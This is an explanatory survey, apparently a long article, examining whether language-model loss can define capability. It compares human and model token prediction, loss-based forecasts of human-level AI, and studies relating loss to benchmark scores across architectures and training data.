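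Some of the gap comes from the tokenizer. People don't know where it will split a word, and near misses still counted as wrong, although the researchers left out tokens that players couldn't enter. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, which made up 62% of the total. It is unclear how much of that change was due to tokenization, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues also cite a neuroscience experiment on a podcast transcript, in which GPT-2 was right 36% of the time, compared with 28% for the pooled guesses of 50 people.

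A first guess reveals nothing about the rest of a person's probabilities, so the second experiment estimated perplexity. Its 54 participants read up to 120 tokens and saw two candidates for the next one, the real token and one that GPT-2-small had produced. They then chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the real one. The answers give ratios between probabilities, and ratios are enough. Suppose there were only three tokens in the vocabulary, and someone thought the real one twice as likely as the second and four times as likely as the third. Relative to the real token, the three probabilities are 1, 1/2 and 1/4. They sum to 1.75, so the person's probability for the real token is 1/1.75, or 57%. In general, if h is the person's probability for a token, y is the real next token and x runs over the whole vocabulary,

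h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x) / h(y)]

Nobody can answer 50,000 questions about each position, so the researchers estimated the sum from about ten alternatives. They drew these from GPT-2-small and weighted each answer to correct for that model producing some alternatives more often than others. A scoring rule removed the reward for recognising which alternatives GPT-2 tends to produce.

The estimated human perplexity, based on 1,640 comparisons, was higher than that of GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million parameters. This second result is less reliable than the first. It is based on only 120 positions in the text, and the method assumes that everyone has the same probabilities and penalises people who are bad at putting numbers on their confidence. Some players also found the scoring hard to follow. When the researchers rounded all the answers more coarsely, the models' perplexity rose sharply but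 human perplexity hardly changed, which suggests that the fine gradations in people's answers carried little information. One of the researchers later called the original results slightly overstated and was no longer sure how people compare with GPT-2-small. The revised paper's main claim is that people predict worse than GPT-2-large or GPT-Neo-1.3B, which are still small by recent standards.

The older experiments could not have settled this. Their range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character corresponds to a perplexity between 7 and 58, at 4.5 characters per token. The three GPT-Neo and GPT-J models that Shlegeris and colleagues tested on a broad text collection scored 12 to 29, which is within that range.

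### More intelligent than people, or on the wrong scale

GPT-2-large tended to lose coherence after a few paragraphs, and it was far weaker than a person at most tasks. Yet if intelligence is defined by loss on web text, it was more intelligent than the people who played the game. It is much easier to believe that loss on web text does not define intelligence across different kinds of system. A narrower definition could still rank language models against each other, but a person's loss would not mark human-level ability, since a model can reach that loss without a person's abilities.

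A model can predict text well and still write poorly. Suppose a model follows the true probabilities 99% of the time and otherwise produces a nonsense token. On human text its loss is only 0.01 nats above the floor, because it gives every real token 99% of the probability it should. Yet a thousand tokens of its own writing will contain about ten nonsense tokens. The loss averages over what people write, so the excess is D(p‖q), while the errors in the model's own output depend on D(q‖p), which is infinite in this example. People, by contrast, seldom write nonsense but can't say how likely each possible token is. Shlegeris and colleagues similarly argue that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all of them, including details that don't affect how well the text reads.

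Several critics thought the contest unfair. People call a Go program superhuman by comparing it with the best players from a large population, who trained for years, and five hours of guessing tokens is far less preparation. Serious training might well make people better than GPT-2-small at predicting tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues think it very unlikely that even the best people would beat much larger models, but nobody has trained hard enough to test this.

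The comparison is also uneven. A language model reads far more text than a person could in a lifetime, and it receives tokens directly, while a person has to read a screen and turn a vague expectation into a definite answer. A model trained on only as much text as a person reads would probably do worse than the person. That is a good argument that people learn more efficiently, but under the loss definition, capability depends only on how well a system predicts now, regardless of how it learned. Receiving tokens directly doesn't invalidate the comparison either, just as a calculator is still better at arithmetic than a person even though it doesn't have to read the sum off a page.

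A subtler version of the complaint is that the brain predicts language much better than people can report, so the game doesn't measure their real loss. One critic proposed estimating that loss from how well people read, write and do mathematics. This estimate can't be used to defend the loss definition, because it assumes that high ability implies low loss, which is the point in dispute.

Other writers accept the surprising conclusion and say that tests designed for people understate language models. In the sentence "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", people would think it worth testing whether someone can predict the next word, "Kenya", but not whether they can predict "capital" after "the". Both predictions count equally toward the training loss. These writers argue that exams cover only the few predictions people care about and have practised most, so a model trained on everything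 that rivals people on exams must be far ahead of them across all predictions. One essayist concluded that GPT-4 was already well past human intelligence.

Examinations do sample a narrow part of text prediction that favors humans, as the argument says. But counting every token equally is also a choice of weights, and it isn't obviously neutral. Much of the average loss comes from details such as which of two synonyms a writer picked or how a web page lays out its date. Someone who can't predict these details is hardly worse off, and calling GPT-2-large more intelligent because it predicts them better has little to do with what people usually mean by the word.

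### Human level as writing that passes for a person's

Matthew Barnett's *Forecasting progress in language models* (2021) tried to forecast human-level AI from loss. It fitted straight lines to the best published results on several text collections and extended them to estimate when loss would reach 0.6 bits per character, a figure taken from Shannon's lower bound. By one method the average date was December 2024, although the date for one collection was 2034.

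Barnett later saw a flaw in setting human level at the loss floor. In the Chinchilla formula, the loss reaches the floor only with infinite parameters and data, so reaching human level would take infinite computation. The floor is also too strict a standard, as Barnett had already noted, because a model that reached it would be superhuman. His *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023) instead puts human level slightly above the floor, at the loss where a judge can no longer tell the model's writing from a person's over the length of some demanding task. This definition doesn't depend on how well people predict tokens. Barnett compares the model to a robot that learns tennis by copying players, which reaches human level when it plays as well as they do, regardless of how well it predicts their next muscle movement.

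The method, which Epoch calls the Direct Approach, rests on the premise that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a model's scientific papers were worse than real ones, a judge could use the defects to tell them apart. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, turn this into a calculation. As in Liu's version of the Turing test, an ideal judge gains evidence with every token at an average rate equal to D, the model's loss above the floor. Stopping at 90% confidence takes about 1.76 nats of evidence on average. A human judge misses most of the evidence and needs s times as many tokens, where s is the "slowdown". The length of text the judge needs is then about

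k = 1.76 × s / D

For Chinchilla, with D at 0.23 nats, a human judge with a slowdown of 50 needs about 380 tokens. D would have to fall to 0.009 for the same judge to need 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long scientific paper. By the original Chinchilla formula, that would take around 10^33 arithmetic operations in training, more than a billion times what Chinchilla used. Barnett's central estimate for transformative AI, AI that would reshape the economy and society, was 10^30 to 10^35 operations with the methods of 2022. He also thought the framework would most likely prove useless for forecasting.

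He was cautious because the inputs are uncertain. Epoch staff estimated the slowdown by judgement, mostly at between 10 and 290, and put the necessary length at roughly 3,000 to 140,000 tokens. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown, in which volunteers would uncover a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses forecasts of investment and technical progress to turn the computation into dates. It includes a warning that the results are not its authors' overall view.

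The estimate depends heavily on the height of the floor. With the constants from the refitted Chinchilla formula, which Besiroglu also worked on, the 10^33 in the example drops to about 6 × 10^30. The kind of text also matters. A developer that has already used all the scientific papers it can find may keep lowering its model's average loss by adding other web pages, without making the model any better at science. An important new paper is by definition unlike the existing ones, so a model could imitate the literature well and discover nothing. Barnett replied that models already wrote original poems, and that better scaling data on scientific text would improve the estimate.

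A more basic problem with the formula is that it relies on the wrong divergence. The loss gives D(p‖q), which determines how quickly a judge reading human text becomes sure that a person wrote it, but catching the model depends on D(q‖p). By the formula, a human judge with a slowdown of 50 would need nearly 9,000 tokens to catch the imaginary model that writes 1% nonsense. But that model produces a nonsense token about once in every hundred, and any reader would notice it. So a low loss doesn't by itself guarantee writing that passes for human.

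Even if it did, the result would only be an upper limit. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere (2023) stresses that being indistinguishable from a human is sufficient for competence but not necessary, because a program can be excellent without resembling a human programmer's work. A critic of Barnett's criterion added that if the task is to write what people write, people are perfect at it by definition and no machine could surpass them.

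Barnett's 2021 trend lines have held up better than his interpretation of them. The base models Kimi-K2-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, with losses of 0.638 and 0.682 bits per byte, have come close to his threshold of 0.6 at roughly the time he expected. The comparison is loose because Shannon's alphabet leaves out capitals and punctuation and the texts are different. Taken at face value, though, it puts both models past Branwen's human level before any post-training, when a model given a question may continue with more questions.

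The Direct Approach is harder to test because it sets a ceiling, of 10^30 operations or more, and success with far fewer operations would not contradict it. Models trained with far fewer now do a good deal of skilled work. Part of this ability comes from post-training, which can reward correct answers whether or not they resemble human writing, so a reader may be able to tell that a machine wrote an answer and still rely on it.

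## Equal loss and equal ability in models trained on the same text

People and language models are too different for loss on web text to rank them sensibly. Language models are much more alike, especially when they are trained on the same text, so if equal loss ever means equal ability, it should do so among models trained this way.

Under what Lourie and colleagues call the perplexity-capability correspondence, models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities. Once a model's loss is known, its size, architecture and training computation would not help predict what it can do. For example, by the Chinchilla formula, a model with 13 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion training tokens should reach the same loss as Gopher, which has over twenty times as many parameters but was trained on about an eighth as much text. If both models learned from the same kind of text,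 the correspondence implies that they would score about the same on every task.

The definition of loss does not guarantee that two models with equal loss have equal ability. Loss is an average over every token in every document, so two models can have the same loss when one is better at predicting poetry and the other at predicting program code. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* gives another reason for doubt. A model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on its loss on that answer. If the training text contained nothing similar, the model has to generalise, and how well it does so may depend on its size as well as its training loss. Only experiments can show whether models with equal loss perform equally well.

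### Three models followed through training

The same paper describes the experiment that gave the idea its present form. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using the same tokenizer and architecture. They trained the two smaller models on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, and tested it on 12 tasks. The tasks covered six skills, each in English and Chinese: recalling facts, choosing how a scene continues, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, answering exam questions and solving math word problems.

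For each task, the researchers plotted the checkpoints' scores against their training loss, and the points for all three models fell on one curve. A large model early in its training scored about the same as a smaller model that had trained for longer to reach the same loss. The rank correlation between score and loss ranged from −0.80 to −0.996 across the tasks. This correlation alone proves little, because almost anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with the scores. The overlap between the models is better evidence, because the largest had 21 times as many parameters as the smallest, and their curves should have separated if size had an effect of its own.

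Checkpoints from the middle of a run are imperfect evidence because they are saved before the final stage of training, when smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters usually lower the loss further. The researchers therefore trained another 28 models from scratch, each with its own complete schedule. These models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Their results also largely fell on common curves.

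The researchers then read losses and scores off the published charts for LLaMA, a family of models from Meta with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Most of these points also followed one trend, except that the largest model scored worse than smaller models with the same loss during the first tenth of its training. The researchers suspect that Meta had smoothed the charts, which would distort the early points most, but they had no checkpoints to test this.

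### Tasks that stay at chance

Eight of the 12 tasks improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese examination set called C-Eval, GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The 28 smaller models never got clearly above chance. Two models that are both guessing will get about the same score, so their agreement means little, and only checkpoints with a loss below 2.2 provide useful evidence on these four tasks.

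The flat stretch could have been an effect of the scoring, since accuracy registers only a model's first choice. The researchers therefore scored MMLU and C-Eval again with two measures that change gradually. One was the probability of the correct option, which also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others). Lower is better, and a model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores

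0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

The Brier score improved before the threshold, but it got no better than 0.75. A model that puts all its probability on one option at random scores 1.5 on average, so it can halve its score by spreading its probability evenly across the options, without learning any answers. Researchers still dispute how to interpret such thresholds generally. The important result for the correspondence between loss and ability is that models of very different sizes began to improve at the same loss.

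### Changing one factor at a time

The Zhipu experiment varied model size and the amount of text, but it did not include radically different architectures or other optimizers, the procedures that adjust the parameters. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested more of these factors, using over 6,000 checkpoints. They changed one factor at a time and compared the new models with the originals. The new models should lie on the old curve unless the factor matters, in which case they should form a new one.

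Their curves relate one loss to another. On one axis is a model's loss on general text, and on the other is its loss on the correct answers to test questions, given the questions. The relation follows what they call a shifted power law:

L(answers) ≈ K × (L(text) − E(text))^κ + E(answers)

The two E terms are the lowest losses that models trained on a given collection of text can reach on the general text and on the answers. K and κ are fitted constants. The formula converts a model's distance above one lowest loss into its distance above the other. If κ is 1, halving the first distance halves the second, and if κ is 2, it cuts the second to a quarter. The researchers estimated both lowest losses by extrapolation before fitting K and κ, so the formula is subject to the uncertainty that affects all such estimates.

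The training text had a large effect on the curve. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for their educational value), C4 (general web pages) and the Pile (a mixed collection) followed different curves, and even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted the curve slightly. The tokenizer made little difference once the researchers measured loss in bits per byte. Changing the model size, the context length (between 1,024 and 3,076 tokens) or the optimizer's settings made almost no difference.

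More surprisingly, Llama and Mamba models trained on the same text followed nearly the same curve, despite their different architectures. Llama is a transformer, in which each token can draw directly on all the tokens before it, while Mamba carries forward a summary of fixed size. The table compares pairs of these models, with about 420 million parameters each, after about 8 billion tokens of training. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag of questions about how an everyday scene continues.

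| Training text | Model | Loss on held-out text of the same kind | Loss on MMLU answers | Loss on ARC-Easy answers | Loss on HellaSwag answers | Average over five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 2.14 | 5.27 | 3.01 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 2.24 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 4.51 | 6.07 | 3.23 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 4.46 | 5.96 | 3.26 | 4.68 |
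| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 5.04 | 6.34 | 2.94 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 5.33 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 4.78 |

The two models in each pair are almost identical on HellaSwag, but the pair trained on FineWeb-Edu differs by 0.46 in loss on ARC-Easy. That is more than half the 0.80 difference between the Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on the Pile. So the abilities of such models are only approximately the same.

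The comparison also doesn't measure ability in the ordinary sense, because it uses the loss on correct answers, not how often a model chooses them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that the formula fits Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, even though Mamba never did better than chance there. For tasks like this, the study shows only that one loss predicts another.

They also report two possible exceptions. One group of publicly available models did not follow the expected curves, perhaps because they use weight tying, in which the same parameters are used to read tokens in and to predict them. And in 2024, Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues found that building up a model's depth in stages during training markedly changed the accuracy models reached at a given perplexity, which suggests that the training method can matter too.

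### Repeated text, paraphrased text and random architectures

Models can be trained on the same text in different forms. Developers who are running out of new text can repeat what they have or use another model to paraphrase it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* compares the two approaches in models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. Some models are trained on the same documents many times, while others are also trained on up to 16 paraphrases of each document, in formats such as tables or lists of questions and answers.

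The researchers plotted scores on five tasks against loss on held-out documents. Both kinds of model fell on a single curve, for each task and for the average. They conclude that validation loss is "a sufficient statistic for downstream capability", meaning that once the loss is known, knowing more about how the model was trained would not improve a prediction of its scores. This extends the correspondence between loss and ability a little, since a table based on an article is a different text from the article. But the paraphrases all came from the original documents, so the result does not show what happens with text from elsewhere. The result is also weaker for hard tasks such as GSM8K, where the researchers compared only the loss on the correct answers.

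Lourie and colleagues want to use small experiments to choose between model designs, and a design that lowers the loss is only worth choosing if it also improves ability. They mostly assume that loss corresponds to ability, but they test this assumption in an appendix. They trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu and tested them on multiple-choice tasks. For one set of models, they picked the architecture at random, with 2 to 48 layers. Models with the same loss had a similar spread of scores whether their architecture was random or carefully designed. Lourie and colleagues interpret this to mean that the training data determine a curve of capabilities, the loss determines a model's place on it, and the scaling law gives the resources needed to get there.

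The appendix adds two qualifications. First, a similar spread of scores is a weaker result than the same score, since any two models with equal loss may still score differently. Second, on some tasks the score does not always rise as the loss falls. The loss could still determine the score on these tasks, so the correspondence can hold. But the model with the lower loss may perform worse, which is a problem for defining capability by loss.

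### The same minimal loss with different results

All the models described so far had losses well above the lowest possible. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied models that had nearly reached that minimum. To know where it was, they used artificial text with known probabilities. They generated the text with a random grammar, with a process that moves between hidden states and produces a word at each one, and with OPT, a language model from Meta, restricted to its 2,000 most common tokens. The models learned to fill in a missing word instead of predicting the next one.

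The tests included identifying the grammatical category at a certain place in a sentence's structure. In most of the tests, the researchers left the model unchanged and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read the answer from the model's internal activity. In others, they fine-tuned the whole model. They found three ways to get different results from models with almost the same minimal loss.

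One way to change accuracy without changing the loss was to continue training after the loss had stopped falling, which kept improving accuracy. Another was to use a larger model. Larger models beat smaller ones with the same loss by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the hidden-state text and 2.0 on the OPT text. Finally, the researchers added a training objective designed to lower accuracy on the tests without raising the loss. In a model with 235 million parameters, the loss rose only from 3.204 to 3.206, but accuracy on one grammar task fell from 49.2% to 42.3%, below that of an ordinary model with 9 million parameters.

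Liu and colleagues also considered a "lookup table", an imaginary model whose internal activity is the list of correct probabilities for the hidden word. Its loss is the lowest possible, yet a probe reading those probabilities got only 39.7% on the same task. The ordinary model's internal activity must therefore have contained useful information about the sentence that a simple classifier could not get from the model's predictions.

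### Flat and sharp minima

Their explanation is that some minima are flatter than others. Imagine the loss as the height of a landscape, with a position for every possible setting of the parameters. Many positions are at the lowest height, but some lie in narrow ravines and others on broad valley floors. Liu and colleagues measure this using the trace of the Hessian, written Tr(H), which adds up how sharply the loss curves upwards along each parameter. If every parameter at a minimum gets a small random nudge of typical size s, the average rise in loss is about

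½ × s² × Tr(H)

A small trace therefore means a flat minimum. At 235 million parameters, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and scored 55.7% on another grammar task, while the spoiled model had a trace of 19.3 and scored 50.2%.

Ordinary training tends to find flat minima because each step uses a random sample of text. Even at the lowest loss, the text remains partly unpredictable, so each sample pushes the parameters in a slightly different direction. Liu and colleagues prove that this variation gradually moves the parameters towards flatter positions, for a simple training procedure with very small steps and under some assumptions about the loss landscape. A larger network can do everything a smaller one can and has other possible settings, so it can find a minimum at least as flat.

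Liu and colleagues use an example about brackets to explain why flatness might help. Suppose every training sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the model has to restore one that is missing. One network counts the two kinds and fills in whichever is short. Another combines many random calculations that happen to give the right answer every time. Both have the lowest possible loss. The new task is to count the surplus of one kind in sequences that need not balance. The counting network already computes what this task needs, while the other computes nothing useful for it. They prove that, in this simplified case, the flattest solution almost always succeeds at the new task after its output layer is retrained a little.

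### Whether the artificial text matters

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* responds that this theory applies only to models close to the minimal loss, and that large language models are far from it. It also notes that Liu and colleagues tested models by training them further, while it tested them only with prompts. Liu and colleagues say that present computing power is not enough to reach the minimal loss on real large-scale text. Their results may therefore not apply to the models people use.

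The difference in testing seems more important than the artificial text. A model at the minimum loss gives every possible word its true probability, so two such models must respond identically to any prompt that could occur in their training text. They can differ only on text unlike anything in training, or in what they can do after further training. The experiments do not contradict the claim that models at the minimum have equal ability on familiar prompts.

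Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability when the loss is well above the minimum, since models can be wrong by the same average amount in many different ways. A plausible explanation for the overlapping curves in the Zhipu experiment is that ordinary training on a given text removes errors in roughly the same order, whatever the size of the network. If so, the match between loss and ability depends on how people train models, and an unusual method could break it, as Saunshi's may have done.

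Some evidence from prompting alone also counts against the correspondence. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Xie and colleagues in which larger models learned better from examples in a prompt than smaller models with similar perplexity. Those experiments also used artificial text, so they don't refute the claim, but they are a reason to test it further on real text.

### Why a regularity is not yet a definition

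The correspondence between loss and ability is reliable enough to be very useful for comparing two designs trained on the same text. It is much less useful for comparing models from different companies, which train on different text. Lourie and colleagues say that changing the data breaks the correspondence. Of the models in the table, the Mamba model trained on C4 had a loss of 3.31 on held-out text from FineWeb-Edu and the one trained on the Pile had 3.32, but the C4 model was clearly better on HellaSwag and the Pile model on MMLU.

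Even if loss corresponded perfectly to ability among models trained on the same text, it would not define capability, because the relation between loss and ability changes with the training text. A model trained on different text can have lower loss and less ability. A definition of capability has to apply to models whatever they learned from, unless it is meant only to rank models within one family.

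If losses and sets of task scores correspond one to one, one can infer a model's loss from its scores as well as its scores from its loss. The experiments then give no reason to define capability by loss and treat the scores as a sign of it, rather than the reverse.

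## Comparing models trained on different text

Training losses are not comparable between models trained on different text, because some text is easier to predict. The Mamba models trained on the Pile and on C4 had losses of 2.75 and 3.17 on held-out text from their own datasets, but nearly equal losses on FineWeb-Edu. A model trained on one sentence repeated a million times would reach a loss near zero and be useless.

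A fair comparison measures every model's loss on the same text, which must be new to all of them. A model trained on a lot of Python will do well on a text full of Python, so under the loss definition, the choice of text can decide which model counts as more capable.

### Thirty-one models on fresh text

To study compression and intelligence, Huang and colleagues collected three texts, one for each area they tested. They used the newest material available so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it.

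| Area | Text for measuring the loss | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | Five, including MMLU, HellaSwag and TriviaQA (general knowledge questions) |
| Coding | 98 million characters from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, mainly in Python | HumanEval, MBPP and DS-1000 |
| Mathematics | 101 million characters of mathematics papers from arXiv, an archive of scientific papers | GSM8K, MATH, SAT-Math and the mathematics part of MMLU |

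Of the 31 models, 19 were general ones from nine families, including Llama, Falcon and Qwen. The other 12 specialised in code or mathematics and were tested only in their own field. In each area, average scores plotted against bits per character lay close to a straight line, with a correlation of about −0.95. When the three areas were pooled, the correlation was −0.93 and the typical distance from the line was 3.1 percentage points.

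The correlation of −0.95 between loss and average score is impressive because the models differed in training text, tokenizer, size and architecture. Its square is 0.90, so loss accounts for about 90% of the variation in average scores. However, the general models ranged from 6 to 72 billion parameters, and a high correlation is easier to get when models differ greatly in strength. Loss is a poor guide to which of two models will do better when their scores are within three points of each other.

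The study uses average benchmark scores as a proxy for intelligence, so it can show how closely the loss and task definitions agree, but not which is right when they differ. They differed for the three Qwen models, which scored higher in mathematics than their loss predicted.

Huang and colleagues suspected that Qwen had trained on the test material. To check, they took the 20% of tokens in each question to which a model gave the lowest probability, and averaged the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A low average means that the model gave even these tokens fairly high probabilities, probably because the question was in its training data. Qwen's averages were unusually low on the training questions of GSM8K and on both the training and test questions of MATH, so the researchers left Qwen out when fitting the line for mathematics. Excluding it was reasonable because the check doesn't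 depend on how far a model is from the line.

The DeepSeek-Coder models also scored consistently above the line on coding. Huang and colleagues guessed that the developer had private training data that resembled the tests, but they had no way to verify this and kept the models in the analysis. These high scores are harder to dismiss than scores that come from memorised answers, because a model trained on thousands of similar exercises can actually do the task. By the task definition, DeepSeek-Coder was better at writing short programs than its loss on GitHub code suggested.

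The strong correlations also depended on matching the text to the tests. The correlation was much weaker between mathematics scores and loss on web pages, and between knowledge scores and loss on GitHub code. For MMLU, which draws on examinations and textbooks, scores had a correlation of −0.89 with loss on web pages and −0.93 with loss on textbooks. When models solved GSM8K problems by writing small programs, loss on a mixture of Python code and mathematics papers predicted the scores better than loss on either alone. The amount of text mattered less, and on the knowledge tests the correlation stopped improving at about 3 million characters.

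### A straight line or a curve

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried the coding comparison with several newer models in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* and at first found no clear correlation. They attributed this to problems with the scores. Base models often answer in the wrong format or write a placeholder such as "todo" instead of the program, and some have seen so many exercises with solutions during pretraining that their scores are inflated.

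The researchers therefore trained every model briefly on up to 4,995 examples in the required format, stopping once no more than about 1% of its answers were empty. They took the examples from sources the models had probably already seen, so that the training would teach the format without adding skill. On one benchmark, the number of empty answers from StarCoder2-3B, a small code model, fell from 136 to 1. Whether this training makes the test fairer depends on how the task is defined, because a model that could solve the problem but writes "todo" is no use to someone who needs a working program.

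After this treatment, the researchers tested models from nine families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks that covered writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code. They measured loss on two collections, private company code and 17 million characters from GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024. New repositories often contain copies of old code, so they also removed near-duplicates. The public collection covered nine programming languages, and 41% of it was Python.

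On both collections, the logarithm of the score followed a straight line, with a correlation of −0.956:

log(score) = a − b × (bits per character)

Here a and b are fitted constants. On this curve, equal reductions in loss multiply the score by the same factor, whereas on a straight line they would add the same number of points. If one reduction raises the score from 20 to 30, the next raises it to 45 and the one after that to 67.5. A fourth would take it to 101, so the curve has to flatten before the score reaches 100. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that Huang's team saw a straight line because a short stretch of such a curve looks nearly straight.

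The curve's typical error was 0.057, compared with 0.115 for a straight line, but the researchers don't state whether they measured both errors on the same scale. An error in the logarithm of a score can't be compared directly with an error in the score, so the case for the curve is weaker than these figures suggest. Both shapes rank models in the same order, because a lower loss predicts a higher score on each, but the choice between them affects claims about how much better one model is than another and forecasts of what a future model will score.

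Scores on individual tests fit the curve less closely than the average score did. Scores for repairing code were scattered, partly because there were few test cases, and the fit was worse for SQL than for Python. On McEval, a benchmark covering many programming languages, some Qwen models scored in single digits because they kept producing repetitive nonsense after their answers. OpenCoder-1.5B beat the larger OpenCoder-8B only because it did better in C and C++.

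### Eighteen tasks out of 46

A line or curve that fits well would let developers train small, cheap models and predict how an expensive one will perform. In 2024, Samir Gadre and colleagues trained models of various sizes on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. The relation they used was

score ≈ a × e^(c × loss) + b

where a, b and c are again fitted constants. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, by Lourie, Hu and Cho, returned to these results and examined the tasks one at a time. Only 18 of the 46, or 39%, followed the formula closely. The researchers sorted the rest into five irregular patterns.

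| Pattern | What happens to the score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves along the fitted curve |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction, for example by improving and then getting worse |
| Noisy | It improves overall, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | It stays low, then rises steeply in an S-shaped curve |

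The 39% measures how many tasks developers can forecast with this formula, and it understates how often lower loss goes with better performance. In the breakthrough pattern, the models with the lowest losses still perform best, although nobody could have predicted their scores from the early, flat part of the curve. A noisy task may also have a real trend. The inverse and nonmonotonic patterns are stronger evidence against the loss definition, because there the model with the lower loss, which is more capable by that definition, does worse on the task.

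### Changing the common text

Lourie, Hu and Cho also showed how much a comparison between models depends on the text used to measure their losses. They tested models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama, first on C4's web pages and then on code in 100 programming languages.

On HellaSwag, which tests how an everyday scene continues, the two groups of models followed the same curve when the common text was C4. With program code as the common text, the C4 models appeared far better, reaching high scores even with poor losses. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, the RedPajama models did better for a given loss on web pages, while the C4 models did better for a given loss on code.

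A likely reason is that RedPajama contains much more program code than C4, which contains very little. A model trained on C4 needs to be stronger overall to predict code as well as one trained on RedPajama, so if the two have equal losses on code, the C4 model will tend to be better at understanding stories. Loss on either text accurately measures how well a model predicts that text, but the model's training may have prepared it for one much better than for the other.

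The choice of validation text can also affect comparisons between model designs. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) compares models that read tokens with models that read single bytes. As training continued, their loss curves soon crossed on one validation text but had not yet crossed on another. A developer who looked at only one of these texts could choose the wrong design.

### The same benchmark in two laboratories

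Some of the irregularity comes from the benchmarks. Gadre's tasks overlap with ten that Ian Magnusson and colleagues used in a 2025 study, and both groups trained some of their models on C4. Lourie, Hu and Cho measured the C4 loss of 200 of Magnusson's checkpoints to plot both sets of results on the same axes.

The two sets of results differed clearly on three of the ten tasks. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in Gadre's results, because Magnusson's models covered too narrow a range of losses to show one. MMLU scores improved in both, but the trends differed in shape and scatter.

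The groups used different architectures, prompts and numbers of solved examples. Gadre's version of CommonsenseQA also had fewer answer options, which raises the score a model can get by guessing. Lourie, Hu and Cho excluded another task because an error in the testing software had marked the wrong answers as correct.

These findings are at least as much a problem for task scores as for loss. Two laboratories can agree on a model's loss on C4 if they use the same context length, but the scores they report on "CommonsenseQA" may come from different tests. Defining capability by tasks therefore requires specifying the prompt, the options and the marking as carefully as defining it by loss requires specifying the text.

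### Averages, stronger models and matching text

Huang's results look very regular and Gadre's very irregular, but they are compatible, partly because Huang's main results are averages. If scores on each of 12 tests typically stray from the trend by 6 points, independently, their average strays by only 6/√12, or about 1.7 points. An average can also hide a test on which lower loss goes with worse performance, if the other tests improve.

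*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares seven ways of altering the training text, such as having a model read it from right to left. Every alteration lowered the validation loss, and all seven models beat the 41.0% average on five benchmarks of the model trained on unaltered text. But ranking the seven by loss did not give exactly the same order as ranking them by average accuracy, and the researchers considered single benchmarks too noisy to rank the methods.

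Averaging explains only part of the difference, because Huang and colleagues also found strong correlations on most single benchmarks. Their models were also much stronger than Magnusson's, which had between 20 million and 1 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues included only well-trained models because weak models' scores are mostly noise, and they warn that their conclusion may not apply to models that have not yet acquired the abilities being tested. When small models are mostly guessing, random variation can look like any of the irregular patterns.

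The difference in strength may also explain why Huang's models lie near a single line even though Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on different text follow different curves. If the differences between weak and strong models are large enough, they hide the smaller shifts caused by the training text. A developer choosing between two similar models would still encounter those shifts.

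Loss also predicts task performance better when it is measured on suitable text. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) followed a code model through 20 checkpoints. Loss on ordinary held-out training text had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.54 with performance on programming tasks. Loss on validation sets built for the purpose correlated consistently better.

### Choosing the text by its results

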